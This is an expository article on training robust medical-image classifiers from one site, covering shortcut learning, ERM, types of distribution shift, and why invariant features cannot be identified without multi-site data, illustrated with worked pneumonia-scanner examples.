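# Training robust classifiers from a single site: what can and cannot be learned without multi-site data

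## The problem of having one training site

A classifier is a program that takes an input X, such as a chest X-ray, and predicts a label Y, such as whether the patient has pneumonia. Developers build one by fitting a statistical model to past examples whose labels they know. Those examples come from a particular source, such as one hospital, one camera network or one company's customers. Each source is called a site, or environment, and has its own joint distribution P(X, Y), which describes how often each combination of input and label occurs there. A hospital that buys a classifier trained at another hospital needs out-of-distribution generalisation, which means good performance on data whose distribution differs from that of the training data.

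Most methods for training robust classifiers compare data from several sites. Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* that differences across environments help to separate associations peculiar to the observed data from relationships that stay stable when the system behind the data changes. A developer with one site has no second distribution to compare with the first, and must get the same information some other way or do without it.

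### A hospital and its portable scanner

Suppose a hospital trains a pneumonia classifier on its own chest X-rays. Staff use a fixed machine in the radiology department for most patients and a portable scanner at the bedside for those too ill to move. Many of the sickest patients have pneumonia, so at this hospital, images from the portable scanner show pneumonia more often than images from the fixed machine.

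*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley et al., 2018) analyses 42,396 radiographs from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, most of them portable scans of patients too unstable to travel. Even among the portable scans, pneumonia was more common on the inpatient wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). A neural network trained to identify the department from the image alone correctly classified all 6,254 test images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored images from one manufacturer with inverted colours and distinctive text. Zech and colleagues warn that a pneumonia model could learn to assign portable radiographs a higher probability of disease.

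Scanner type would then be a shortcut, or spurious feature, because it predicts the label at the training site but its relation to the label can change at other sites. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) groups many such cases under the term "shortcut learning", including networks that recognise cows by the grass around them. An invariant feature, by contrast, has the same relation to the label at every site considered.

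A shortcut based on portable scanners may keep working if every hospital uses them for the same kind of patient. Zech and colleagues point out that a model that relies on such a shortcut can still be of little clinical use. Their example is a detector of collapsed lungs that responds to the chest tube used as treatment, and so misses patients who have not yet been treated.

### Ordinary training and the held-out test

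Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The developer chooses a loss ℓ, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse, and searches for the classifier f with the smallest average loss on the n training examples:

$$\hat f=\arg\min_f \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

The average training loss estimates the risk $R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(f(X),Y)]$, the expected loss under the site's distribution $P$. The formula does not distinguish signs of disease from signs of the scanner. Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* that predictive models are sensitive to spurious correlations because empirical risk minimisation (ERM) minimises average risk, which a non-causal signal can lower as well as a causal one.

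In a hypothetical hospital, 30% of patients have pneumonia. The hospital uses its portable scanner for 80% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of those without it. The visible signs in the lungs alone give the wrong diagnosis for 25% of patients, and this rate is the same for sick and well patients and for either scanner. A rule that uses only the lungs therefore misclassifies 25% of patients, and a rule that uses only the scanner misclassifies 20%. The best rule using both predicts pneumonia only when the image is portable *and* the lungs look infected, and it misclassifies 15.5%. With enough data, ERM learns this rule.

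Developers usually test a classifier on a randomly held-out part of their data, which does not expose the problem. Random division gives the training and test sets the same distribution, so the portable scanner is as strongly associated with pneumonia in the test images as in the training images. The combined rule scores 84.5% on the held-out patients and the lung rule scores 75%, so a developer who trusts the test picks the combined rule.

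In a toy experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than chance once the shapes could appear anywhere. Shape, location and the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) are each enough to solve the original task, so testing on similar pictures cannot show which of the three a network uses.

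Cross-validation, which repeats the random division several times, cannot detect shortcuts either. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues observe in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* (2024) that traces of the acquisition process spread equally over training and test folds. The problem differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones from the same source. Zech and colleagues stopped training when performance on separate tuning data stopped improving, and reported every result on held-out images, but these precautions do not solve the shortcut problem. A high internal score is good evidence about next month's patients at the same hospital if its practices do not change, but weak evidence about patients at another hospital. Ong Ly and colleagues found that AUROC was 0.20 lower on average at other hospitals. AUROC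 is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, and it runs from 0.5 (chance) to 1.

### Arrows, confounders and the direction of the task

A causal graph shows where the data come from, which helps in discussing what might change between hospitals. It has a point for each variable and an arrow for each direct influence. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) defines an arrow from A to B to mean that forcing A to take other values would change how likely the values of B are, with everything else held constant. If A has arrows to both B and D, then B and D tend to occur together even though neither affects the other. That association disappears among cases that share the same value of A.

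In the hospital example, the disease alters the lungs and therefore the image (Y → X), and the type of scanner, C, also alters the image (C → X). Y and C are correlated because of the hospital's policy on which patients to image in bed. That makes C a confounder in the broad sense common in this field: a variable that influences both the input and the label, or that is correlated with the label for reasons that can change. Researchers draw confounders in two ways. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which describes a software library for data pooled from different sources, treats the source of a record as a common cause, X ← C → Y. *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2021) lets C and Y be correlated without either causing the other, often because of where the data were collected. The scanner fits the second diagram better because a bedside X-ray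 doesn't cause pneumonia, but the fit is imperfect because pneumonia can confine patients to bed and so affect which scanner is used. The important point for the classifier is that the strength of the correlation depends on policy. An unrecorded confounder is labeled U instead of C.

A prediction task is causal if the features X cause the label Y, and anti-causal if Y causes X, as when a disease causes the signs seen in an image. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) proposes checking whether digitally editing the image before the label was assigned could have changed the label. Editing a photograph of the skin would not change a biopsy result, so predicting the result from the photograph is anti-causal. Editing a scan could change the tumour outline that a radiologist draws on it, so predicting the outline is causal.

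Labels taken from radiology reports are hard to classify as causal or anti-causal, because the radiologist reads the image but may also have seen blood tests. The Mount Sinai labels came from such reports, using a language-processing program that marked an image positive whenever the report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. In the running example, Y is the disease itself unless stated otherwise, so the task is anti-causal.

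### Three ways in which a second hospital can differ

In *covariate shift*, the input distribution P(X) changes but P(Y | X) stays the same. For example, the second hospital has older patients, but its radiologists, whose readings serve as labels, would read any given image the same way as those at the first.

*Label shift* is a change in how common each label is, P(Y), while P(X | Y) stays the same. For example, pneumonia may be rarer in an outpatient clinic but look the same in the patients who have it.

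*Confounding shift* is a change in the association between the confounder and the label. For example, the second hospital might use its portable scanner on everyone recovering from a hip operation, so a portable image would no longer be a sign of pneumonia.

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) derives all three kinds of shift from a change in one hidden variable, U. Covariate shift occurs when U → X → Y, and label shift when U → Y → X. P(Y|X) stays the same in the first case and P(X|Y) in the second, so a developer can use what stays the same to adapt the classifier to a new site. For label shift, if the developer knows the prevalence of pneumonia at the new site, for instance, Castro and colleagues recommend weighting each training example by the ratio of new to old prevalence for its label.

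When U has arrows to both X and Y, the shift is a confounding shift, and P(X), P(Y), P(X | Y) and P(Y | X) can all change at once. P(X, Y | U) stays fixed, but Reddy and colleagues note that this regularity does not appear in the data when U is unobserved. An earlier paper on text classification, *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (2017), treats this problem as distinct from covariate shift and aims for a classifier that is robust to changes in the relation between the label and an outside confounder.

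The distinction affects which remedy works. Butler and colleagues imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Investigators see that the inputs have a different distribution and reweight the data, but this helps little. The second hospital uses different monitors, so the remedy is to calibrate the measurements. In practice, moving a model to a new site often involves several changes at once, which Butler and colleagues consider the normal case in healthcare.

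### What "robust" has to mean

No classifier can work at every conceivable hospital. If the differences have no limits, Castro and colleagues point out, performance after the move can be arbitrarily poor. A claim of robustness therefore needs a list of the distributions it covers. Call that family 𝒫. The worst-case risk of a classifier f is

$$\sup_{P\in\mathcal{P}} R_P(f),$$

where sup, the supremum, is in effect the highest risk that f reaches anywhere in the family. A classifier is robust over 𝒫 if this number is low, and a robust training method looks for the f that makes it as low as possible. ERM is the special case in which 𝒫 holds nothing but the training distribution, as Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, remark.

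The classifier's robustness then depends on the choice of 𝒫. One common choice is every distribution within some distance of the training data. Yang and colleagues object that a distance large enough to cover the relevant shifts may also include shifts that could never occur, while a smaller distance may exclude relevant ones. Data from two sites can help to define 𝒫. Berarducci and colleagues start from the average of two environments and extend 𝒫 in the directions in which the two differ, by an amount that the user sets. With one site there is no such difference to use, so someone has to specify 𝒫 from knowledge of how hospitals work.

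Makar and colleagues do this for a recorded confounder. Leaving aside some detail, their family keeps P(Y) and P(X | Y, C) as they are at the training site and lets P(C | Y) become anything at all. In the running example, hospitals may send any patients they like to the portable scanner, but the prevalence of pneumonia stays the same, and so does the look of a sick or healthy chest on each machine. The worst case is then easy to compute. Let r(y, c) be the error rate among patients with label y and scanner c. The risk at any hospital in the family is a weighted average of these four numbers, and it peaks when all patients with a given label fall into the group where the classifier does worse:

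$$\sup_{P\in\mathcal{P}} R_P(f)=\sum_y P(y)\,\max_c r(y,c).$$

For the combined rule, that means a hospital where every pneumonia patient gets the fixed machine and every other patient gets the portable one. The rule misses every pneumonia case there and raises false alarms for 25% of the other patients, so its risk is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.475.

| Rule | Error at the training hospital | Error where half of all patients, sick or well, get the portable scanner | Worst error over the family |
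|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner only | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| Lungs only | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Both | 15.5% | 27.5% | 47.5% |

The ranking of the rules depends on the family of hospitals considered. If every hospital's rates of portable scanner use were within four percentage points of the training hospital's 80% and 20%, the combined rule would err on at most 17.1% of patients and would be the right one to deploy. Whether to give up a shortcut therefore depends partly on a judgement about where the classifier will be used.

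A developer can check robustness defined this way if three conditions hold. Someone must have recorded C. The data must contain all four combinations of label and scanner, a requirement known as overlap. Finally, the distribution of images given Y and C must be the same at other hospitals, which fails as soon as one of them buys a different make of scanner.

### Variation inside one site

Butler and colleagues allow an environment to be a hospital, a period or a study, and one hospital contains many wards, devices and years. PadChest, a public collection of X-rays from the San Juan Hospital in Alicante, shows how uneven a single site can be. In the training portion used in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026), there were 219 cases of collapsed lung among the 34,439 images from one make of scanner, but only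 29 among the 34,683 from another.

Pedersen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal layers of MedCLIP, a medical model pre-trained on images and text. The classifier on the final layer reached an AUROC of 0.875 for collapsed lung, but confidence rose across the layers in a pattern that resembles reliance on scanner noise. The evidence is weak because one scanner make contributed only four positive cases to the test set. The PadChest dataset records the scanner, so developers can see the imbalance and address it.

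In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) used 23,602 hip radiographs with records of the scanner, department, date, technician and priority of the order. Their image model detected fractures with an AUROC of 0.78 on a random test set. When they chose test cases so that fracture was equally likely across the patient and hospital variables, the AUROC fell to 0.52, about chance. They could not have run this second test without the records. Such a drop is not inevitable, since another group's hip-fracture model kept its AUROC of 0.99 under the same kind of check, though with fewer variables to balance.

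Zech and colleagues discovered that Mount Sinai's images came from different makes of scanner only after going through images by hand. A developer who does not know which device produced each image cannot balance, reweight or test by device. Even a hospital that records this information can only record the variation it has, and Castro and colleagues stress that nothing guarantees performance under kinds of variation missing from the training data.

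Records of X and Y from one hospital are not enough to determine which features would still predict Y at another, because different causal graphs can produce identical records. Yang and colleagues obtain a form of robustness from a single distribution, but to recover the causal prediction rule they assume a particular mechanism for Y, and its causal interpretation "cannot be tested from one distribution alone". What further records or assumptions must a developer add to one site's (X, Y) data to keep the worst-case risk low over a specified family of hospitals?

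## What the data of one site determine and what they leave open

With enough patients, a hospital can estimate its own joint distribution P(X, Y) as precisely as it likes. That is enough to find the best classifier for its own future patients, as long as its practices stay the same. It can even be enough to find a good classifier for another hospital, if the developer knows how the two differ. Write P for the distribution at the training hospital and Q for the distribution at the new one. If every combination of image and label that occurs under Q can also occur under P, the risk of a classifier f at the new hospital is a weighted average over the training hospital's patients:

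$$R_Q(f)=\mathbb{E}_P\left[w(X,Y)\,\ell(f(X),Y)\right],\qquad w(x,y)=\frac{Q(x,y)}{P(x,y)}.$$

The weight w(x, y) is how many times more common image x with label y is at the new hospital than at the original one. Under covariate shift, it depends only on the image and equals Q(x)/P(x). Under label shift, it depends only on the label and equals Q(y)/P(y). Under confounding shift, it depends on how the confounder's association with the label has changed, and if nobody recorded the confounder, X and Y alone do not determine the weight. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) states that adapting a classifier to a new distribution is impossible without assumptions about how the joint distribution changes.

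### When only the mix of inputs changes

Covariate shift is the easy case because P(Y | X) stays fixed, and a flexible model trained with ERM learns P(Y | X) if the loss rewards accurate probabilities. The usual choice is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true label. At the second hospital with older patients, where radiologists' readings serve as labels, the model's probabilities are as correct as at the original site, so the developer does not need to change the model.

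This holds only within the training support, the set of inputs that can occur at the training hospital. If the hospital treats no children, its records contain nothing about how a radiologist reads a child's chest image. The model will still output a number for a child, but that number comes from the form of the model rather than from data on children.

The model must also be flexible enough to represent P(Y | X). Suppose radiologists at both hospitals read a certain faint shadow as pneumonia in 20% of younger patients and 60% of older ones, and that age is visible in the image. A flexible model learns both numbers and stays correct whatever the mix of ages. A model too simple to take age into account learns a single number for everyone with the shadow. If half of those patients are older at the training hospital, it learns 40%, but at a hospital where 90% of them are older, the correct figure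 is 56%. Weighting each older training patient by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each younger one by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 brings the average to 56%. The developer has to know the new hospital's age mix to compute those weights.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove results for both kinds of model. A model is *well specified* if some setting of its parameters gives the true P(Y | X). For such models, maximum likelihood, which is ERM with the log loss, is minimax optimal using the training site's data alone. That means no other method has a lower worst-case error, up to a constant factor, and this includes methods that reweight the examples. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, the excess risk at the new site is at most of the order

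$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\left(\mathcal{I}_T\,\mathcal{I}_S^{-1}\right)}{n},$$

where n is the number of training examples. The matrices $\mathcal{I}_S$ and $\mathcal{I}_T$ are Fisher informations, which measure how much a typical example from the training site (S) or the new site (T) reveals about the parameters. In linear regression, if the inputs are uncorrelated and average zero at the training site, the trace has one term per input: its mean square at the new site divided by its mean square at the training site. An input that varies equally at both sites adds 1 to the sum. An input that barely varied in training adds far more, so the developer needs many more examples, but more examples from the same site do reduce the error.

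When the model is misspecified, maximum likelihood loses this guarantee. Ge and colleagues show that the weighted version is then optimal in certain worst cases, provided the weights have an upper bound. They argue that large modern models come close to being well specified. That is plausible, but their main theorem also assumes that the training loss has a single minimum (they relax this somewhat), and a deep network's loss usually has many. They also cite a proof that ordinary training is suboptimal under covariate shift for a class of kernel methods, which have no fixed number of parameters. The result is encouraging, but a flexible model does not by itself guarantee that ordinary training is optimal.

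A second training site would add little under covariate shift. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares ERM with invariant risk minimisation, a method that looks for features whose relation to the label is stable across several sites. Under covariate shift, the two methods reach the same solution with unlimited data, and neither is clearly better with limited data.

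### When only the frequency of the disease changes

Label shift, which leaves P(X | Y) alone, makes the classifier's probabilities wrong, but a developer who knows the new class frequencies can correct them without retraining. Multiply the probability of each label by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one, then rescale so that the results add up to 1:

$$Q(y\mid x)=\frac{P(y\mid x)\,Q(y)/P(y)}{\sum_{y'}P(y'\mid x)\,Q(y')/P(y')}.$$

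Suppose the model gives a patient a 0.8 probability of pneumonia at a hospital where half of patients have it, and the same image turns up at a clinic where 10% do. Pneumonia is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times as common at the clinic as at the hospital, and its absence is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as common. Weighting the model's probabilities by these ratios gives 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for pneumonia and 0.2 × 1.8 = 0.36 for its absence, so the probability of pneumonia at the clinic is 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36), or about 0.31. In both places, a sick patient is four times as likely as a well one to produce this image, but the clinic has nine well patients for every sick one, so the odds of pneumonia there are 4 to 9.

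*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, a 2025 paper on calibration, label shift and error costs, derives the same adjustment, which subtracts the same constant (here ln 9, about 2.2) from every patient's log-odds. The ranking of patients does not change, so neither does the AUROC. But with a cut-off at 0.5, this patient's classification changes from positive to negative.

The calculation works only if 80% of patients with a score of 0.8 at the training hospital had pneumonia. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) warns that classifiers often give over-confident probabilities and need calibrating first. If the true share were only 70%, the correct figure at the clinic would be 21%, not 31%.

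The developer also needs the new prevalence. It may come from medical records or epidemiology, and Lipton and colleagues show how to estimate it from unlabelled images. In the running example, the rule that looks only at the lungs flags 75% of sick patients and 25% of well ones, and under label shift those two rates carry over to the clinic. If π is the clinic's prevalence, the rule flags a share 0.75π + 0.25(1 − π) of its patients. If it flags 30% of them, π must be 10%, so using the raw share of positive predictions as the estimate would have given a figure three times too high. With more than two classes, the same idea leads to a system of linear equations. Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the truth if P(X | Y) is fixed, every class at the new site also occurs in the training data, and the classifier's error rates differ enough between classes for the equations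 to have a unique solution. Under these conditions, an inaccurate or badly calibrated classifier makes the estimates noisier, but they still converge.

In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) tested the correction on 30 medical image tasks. They calibrated each network on roughly balanced data, then varied the class frequencies in the test set until the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Their correction reweights the calibration data by the expected frequencies and fits both a scale for the network's scores and a constant shift for each class. On the binary tasks, it cut the expected cost of the decisions by an average of 25% compared with no recalibration. The usual recalibration method, which fits only the scale, was not enough. This is consistent with the log-odds calculation above, since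 rescaling cannot subtract a constant.

These are good results, but Godau and colleagues produced each shift by drawing a different mix of classes from the same dataset, so P(X | Y) stayed fixed. The experiment therefore shows how well the correction works when its assumption holds, but not how often the assumption holds between real hospitals. Few researchers seem to be using the correction. Of 53 papers that used the same datasets, only one explicitly mentioned recalibration.

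The assumption can fail in several ways. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) gives the example of tumours that look different across scanners or demographic groups, which changes P(X | Y). Changes in diagnostic criteria can alter what the label means. *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which the new site's annotation standard cannot represent one of the classes. The procedures it tested for estimating class frequencies and detecting the mismatch did not reveal it, and the correction had to come from the cohort's documentation. For cell images, *Reliability Assessment Framework Based on Feature Separability for Pathological Cell Image Classification* (2025) reports that correcting for class frequencies does not always help, and suggests that whether it helps may depend on the quality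 of the learned features and how varied each cell type looks.

In the running example, a wrong assumption can badly distort the prevalence estimate. Suppose the developer estimates prevalence with the rule that uses only the scanner, which flags 80% of sick patients and 20% of well ones at the training hospital, and assumes that these rates also hold at the new hospital. The new hospital has the same prevalence, 30%, but uses its portable scanner for half of its sick patients and half of its well ones, so the rule flags 50% of all patients. Solving 0.8π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.5 gives a prevalence of 50%, and the developer raises every predicted probability even though prevalence hasn't changed. Since 50% is a plausible prevalence, the developer can't detect the mistake from the calculation.

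### Two processes behind one distribution

Covariate shift and label shift are manageable because the developer knows which part of the distribution stays fixed. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, ask what happens when the developer knows only that some features are stable and others are not. Their answer starts with a tiny example, which has two binary features, X1 and X2, and a binary label Y that is 0 or 1 equally often. Say that a feature is "right" when it equals the label. The training data then have this distribution:

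| Case | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both features right | 0.6375 |
| Only X1 right | 0.1125 |
| Only X2 right | 0.2125 |
| Both wrong | 0.0375 |

Across all rows, X1 is right 75% of the time and X2 85%. The data come in equal parts from two sources, perhaps two wards, but nobody recorded which example came from which.

In one process that produces this table, X1 is the invariant feature. X1 is set by a fair coin toss, and Y equals X1 with probability 0.75 and the opposite value otherwise. X2 then equals Y with probability 0.8 in one ward and 0.9 in the other, which averages 0.85. The probability that both features are right is 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375, and the other three rows are 0.75 × 0.15, 0.25 × 0.85 and 0.25 × 0.15.

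In the rival process, X2 is the invariant feature. X2 is set by a fair coin toss, Y then equals X2 with probability 0.85, and X1 equals Y with probability 0.8 in one ward and 0.7 in the other, an average of 0.75. X1 and X2 again both equal Y with probability 0.85 × 0.75 = 0.6375, and the rest of the table is also the same.

A reader who learns that X1 is a shadow in the lung and X2 is a manufacturer's mark on the film can easily choose between the two processes, but that choice relies on knowledge about lungs and scanners that isn't in the table. The raw pixels used to train a neural network don't include the names of the features either.

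ERM chooses a prediction for each combination of X1 and X2. The features agree in 67.5% of cases and are both right in 63.75% of all cases, so the best prediction when they agree is their common value. They disagree in the other 32.5%. X2 is right in 21.25% of all cases here, or 65% of the disagreements, so the best prediction when they disagree is X2. ERM therefore always predicts X2, and it scores 85% in training and on a random held-out test.

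Suppose that at a new hospital the spurious feature is right only 10% of the time, while the invariant feature is as reliable as before. If X1 is the invariant feature, the ERM classifier's accuracy falls from 85% to 10%. If X2 is the invariant feature, the ERM classifier stays at 85%. A classifier that follows X1 instead would have 75% accuracy in the first case and 10% in the second.

| Rule | Training site | New site, if X1 is invariant | New site, if X2 is invariant |
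|---|---|---|---|
| Follow X1 | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| Follow X2 (ERM) | 85% | 10% | 85% |
| Predict only when X1 and X2 agree | 94% of the 67.5% answered | 25% of the 30% answered | 39% of the 22% answered |

Every combination of X1, X2 and Y occurs in the training data, so missing data don't cause the problem. Both versions of the new hospital are reweightings of the training data. If X1 is invariant, the correct weights are 0.1/0.85 (about 0.12) for examples where X2 is right and 0.9/0.15 = 6 for examples where it is wrong. If X2 is invariant, they are 0.1/0.75 (about 0.13) where X1 is right and 0.9/0.25 = 3.6 where it is wrong. A developer could apply either set of weights, but the training data don't contain the information needed to choose between them.

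### Predicting only when the features agree

A developer might try to avoid choosing between X1 and X2 by having the classifier predict only when they agree and passing the other cases to a radiologist. When they agree, it seems not to matter which is spurious. This approach performs well at the training site, where the classifier answers 67.5% of cases and gets 94% of those right.

The classifier fails at the new hospital because the spurious feature is nearly always wrong there, so it agrees with the invariant feature mostly when both are wrong. If X1 is invariant, both features are right in 0.75 × 0.1 = 7.5% of cases and both are wrong in 0.25 × 0.9 = 22.5%. The classifier therefore answers 30% of cases and gets a quarter of those right, which is worse than tossing a coin. If X2 is invariant, accuracy on the answered cases is 39%. The model gives a probability of 94% in exactly these answered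 cases, so high confidence does not protect against the errors.

Even without labels from the new hospital, the developer would at least notice that the features agree much less often than before. That is a useful warning, but it does not show which feature has become unreliable. The features would agree 30% of the time if X1 were still right 75% of the time and X2 only 10%, but also if X2 were still right 85% of the time and X1 about 21%. The distribution of (X1, X2) is identical in the two cases, so even unlimited unlabelled images from the new hospital could not distinguish them.

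### The general theorem

Lin and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that the example generalizes. For any joint distribution P(X, Y) in which some features are invariant and others spurious, there is always a different division of the features that treats at least one spurious feature as invariant and, with the help of some independent noise, generates exactly the same P(X, Y). The input X may be a scrambled version of the features, as pixels are, as long as the scrambling loses no information.

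The proof is short. Call the invariant feature V and the spurious one W, and suppose each is a single number. Any joint distribution factorises in whatever order one likes, so

$$P(v,w,y)=P(w)\,P(y\mid w)\,P(v\mid y,w).$$

Read from left to right, this is a recipe that generates W first, then Y from W, and then V from Y and W. To make it a proper causal process, each step must be a fixed function of the earlier variables and independent noise. A standard way to do this for Y is to draw a number η uniformly between 0 and 1 and let Y be the smallest value y for which P(Y ≤ y | W) is at least η. This gives Y the right conditional distribution. In the example with W = X2, when X2 is 1 the recipe sets Y to 0 if η is at most 0.15 and to 1 otherwise, so Y equals X2 85% of the time. V is generated from Y and W in the same way, using a fresh random number. In the new process W is a direct cause of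 Y and V is not, yet the data have the same distribution. When there are several invariant features, only one of them moves to the end of the recipe in the proof, and all the spurious ones go at the front.

Lin and colleagues count only the direct causes of the label as invariant features. That definition does not fit the running hospital example, where the disease causes the signs in the lungs, but the ambiguity does not depend on it. Consider an anti-causal process in which a coin toss determines Y, X1 equals Y with probability 0.75, and X2 independently equals Y with probability 0.85. This process produces the same table again, and either feature could be the one whose accuracy changes at the next hospital.

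*Nuisances via Negativa* (Puli, Joshi et al., 2022) also considers anti-causal processes of this kind, and reaches a stronger conclusion, which is about accuracy and not just about identifying features. It assumes the developer knows that only the relation between the spurious feature and the label will change, so the family of possible hospitals is quite restricted. Even so, for every learning algorithm there is such a family in which the algorithm, trained on X and Y from one hospital, is at most 50% accurate at another, although one fixed classifier is 90% accurate at every hospital.

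The proof by Puli and colleagues uses two binary features, X1 and X2, that are each right 90% of the time in the training data. In one family of hospitals, X1 is right 90% of the time at every hospital, while the accuracy of X2 can be anything from 0% to 100%. In the second family, the roles are swapped. There are only 16 ways to assign a prediction to the four combinations of two binary features, so they check them all. Only following X1 beats 50% accuracy at every hospital in the first family, but it scores 0% at the hospital in the second family where X1 is always wrong. Both families include the hospital where both features are right 90% of the time, so an algorithm trained there must choose a rule without any information about which family the other hospitals belong to.

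### More patients from the same hospital

The usual response to an uncertain result is to collect more data, and for covariate shift it is a good one, since the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. It does nothing for the choice between X1 and X2. Write P₁ for the distribution of X and Y when X1 is invariant and P₂ for the distribution when X2 is. For any n patients,

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P_1(x_i,y_i)}{P_2(x_i,y_i)}=1,$$

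because the two distributions are equal. Someone who starts out thinking the two processes equally likely will still think so after a million patients. With 1,000 patients the developer knows the accuracy of X2 to within about one percentage point (one standard error), and with a million to within 0.04 points. The extra precision concerns how well X2 predicts Y at this hospital, which was never in doubt.

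Ahuja and colleagues find the same contrast for the models they study. When the unstable features are effects of the label, or share a confounder with it, ERM remains biased even with infinite data. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for data from several sites. In its model, each spurious feature equals the label times a coefficient, plus noise. If the coefficients are the same at every training site, no amount of data is enough to identify the invariant features. So if ten hospitals have the same policy on portable scanners, their data are no more useful for separating the policy's effect from the invariant features than data from one of them.

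Further processing of the same records doesn't help either, because whatever a program computes from X and Y, including artificial "environments" that it makes by sorting or recombining the examples, has the same distribution under P₁ as under P₂. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) shows how recombination can make the problem worse. The paper studies graphs, such as molecules, whose label depends on one part of the graph and is spuriously associated with another. Some methods guess which part is invariant, then create new examples by keeping that part and its label and attaching the other part from a different graph. Suppose the invariant part matches the label 75% of the time and the spurious part 85% of the time, as in the example of X1 and X2. If a method mistakes the spurious part for the invariant one, then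 in the new examples the spurious part still matches the label 85% of the time but the invariant part matches it only 50% of the time, which is chance, so the spurious part looks like the only useful feature.

### What the theorem does not rule out

The theorem rules out identifying the invariant features from P(X, Y) alone, but a developer can still learn a robust classifier from one site. A developer who correctly assumes that X1 is invariant gets a classifier that scores 75% at every hospital. The theorem also leaves open whether ERM will fail at the new hospital. ERM scores 85% there if X2 is the invariant feature, but the same records are also compatible with a score of 10%.

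This explains why some methods that use only X and Y have good reported results on data with shortcuts. They contain an extra, often unstated, assumption that happens to be true of those data. A common one is that an ordinary classifier will rely mainly on the spurious feature, so its mistakes show where that feature is misleading. In experiments on coloured images of digits, Lin and colleagues found that a method of this type did well when the digit's shape was the invariant feature and badly when its colour was. They urge researchers to state such assumptions more explicitly, and their own method uses a recorded auxiliary variable instead.

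Chen and colleagues propose assuming that the invariant and spurious features differ in how strongly they correlate with the label, and that this difference is consistent across the sites behind the pooled data. This assumption excludes exact ties, such as an invariant feature that is right 80% of the time mixed with a spurious one that is right 90% of the time at one site and 70% at another. But both processes in the counterexample of Lin and colleagues satisfy the assumption as written, so it does not resolve the counterexample, although Chen and colleagues say it does. When X1 is invariant, the spurious feature is the stronger one in both wards (80% and 90%, against 75%). When X2 is invariant, the spurious feature is the weaker one in both (80% and 70%, against 85%). The developer must also know whether the stronger or the weaker feature is spurious, which requires information other than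 X and Y.

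## Why invariance methods need several sites

The two processes that could have produced the table of X1 and X2 look the same only because nobody recorded which source each patient came from. If the records showed whether each patient came from site A or site B, the accuracy of each feature at each site would show which process produced the table.

| | X1 at site A | X1 at site B | X2 at site A | X2 at site B |
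|---|---|---|---|---|
| If X1 is invariant | 75% | 75% | 80% | 90% |
| If X2 is invariant | 80% | 70% | 85% | 85% |

In both rows, the pooled accuracies are 75% for X1 and 85% for X2. With 400 patients from each site, the expected gap between sites in the spurious feature's accuracy is more than three standard errors. Data from 800 patients can therefore show which feature is spurious if the site labels are available, but without them even a million patients would not be enough. Invariance methods automate this comparison for inputs with many features, including images, where nobody has listed the features in advance.

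### Testing every set of variables

In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) turned the comparison into a statistical test called invariant causal prediction. It relies on the fact that the distribution of Y given all its direct causes stays the same when something else in the system changes, provided that nothing interferes with Y itself. For every subset of the input variables, including the empty one, the procedure tests whether the distribution of Y given that subset is the same at every site. A fast version fits one linear regression to the pooled data and checks whether its errors have the same mean and variance at each site. The procedure returns the variables that appear in every subset that passes.

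If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, the set of direct causes passes with probability at least 95%. When it passes, the procedure's output can contain only direct causes, because the output includes only variables that belong to every passing set. This guarantee holds no matter how similar the sites are, but if they are very similar, the output may be empty.

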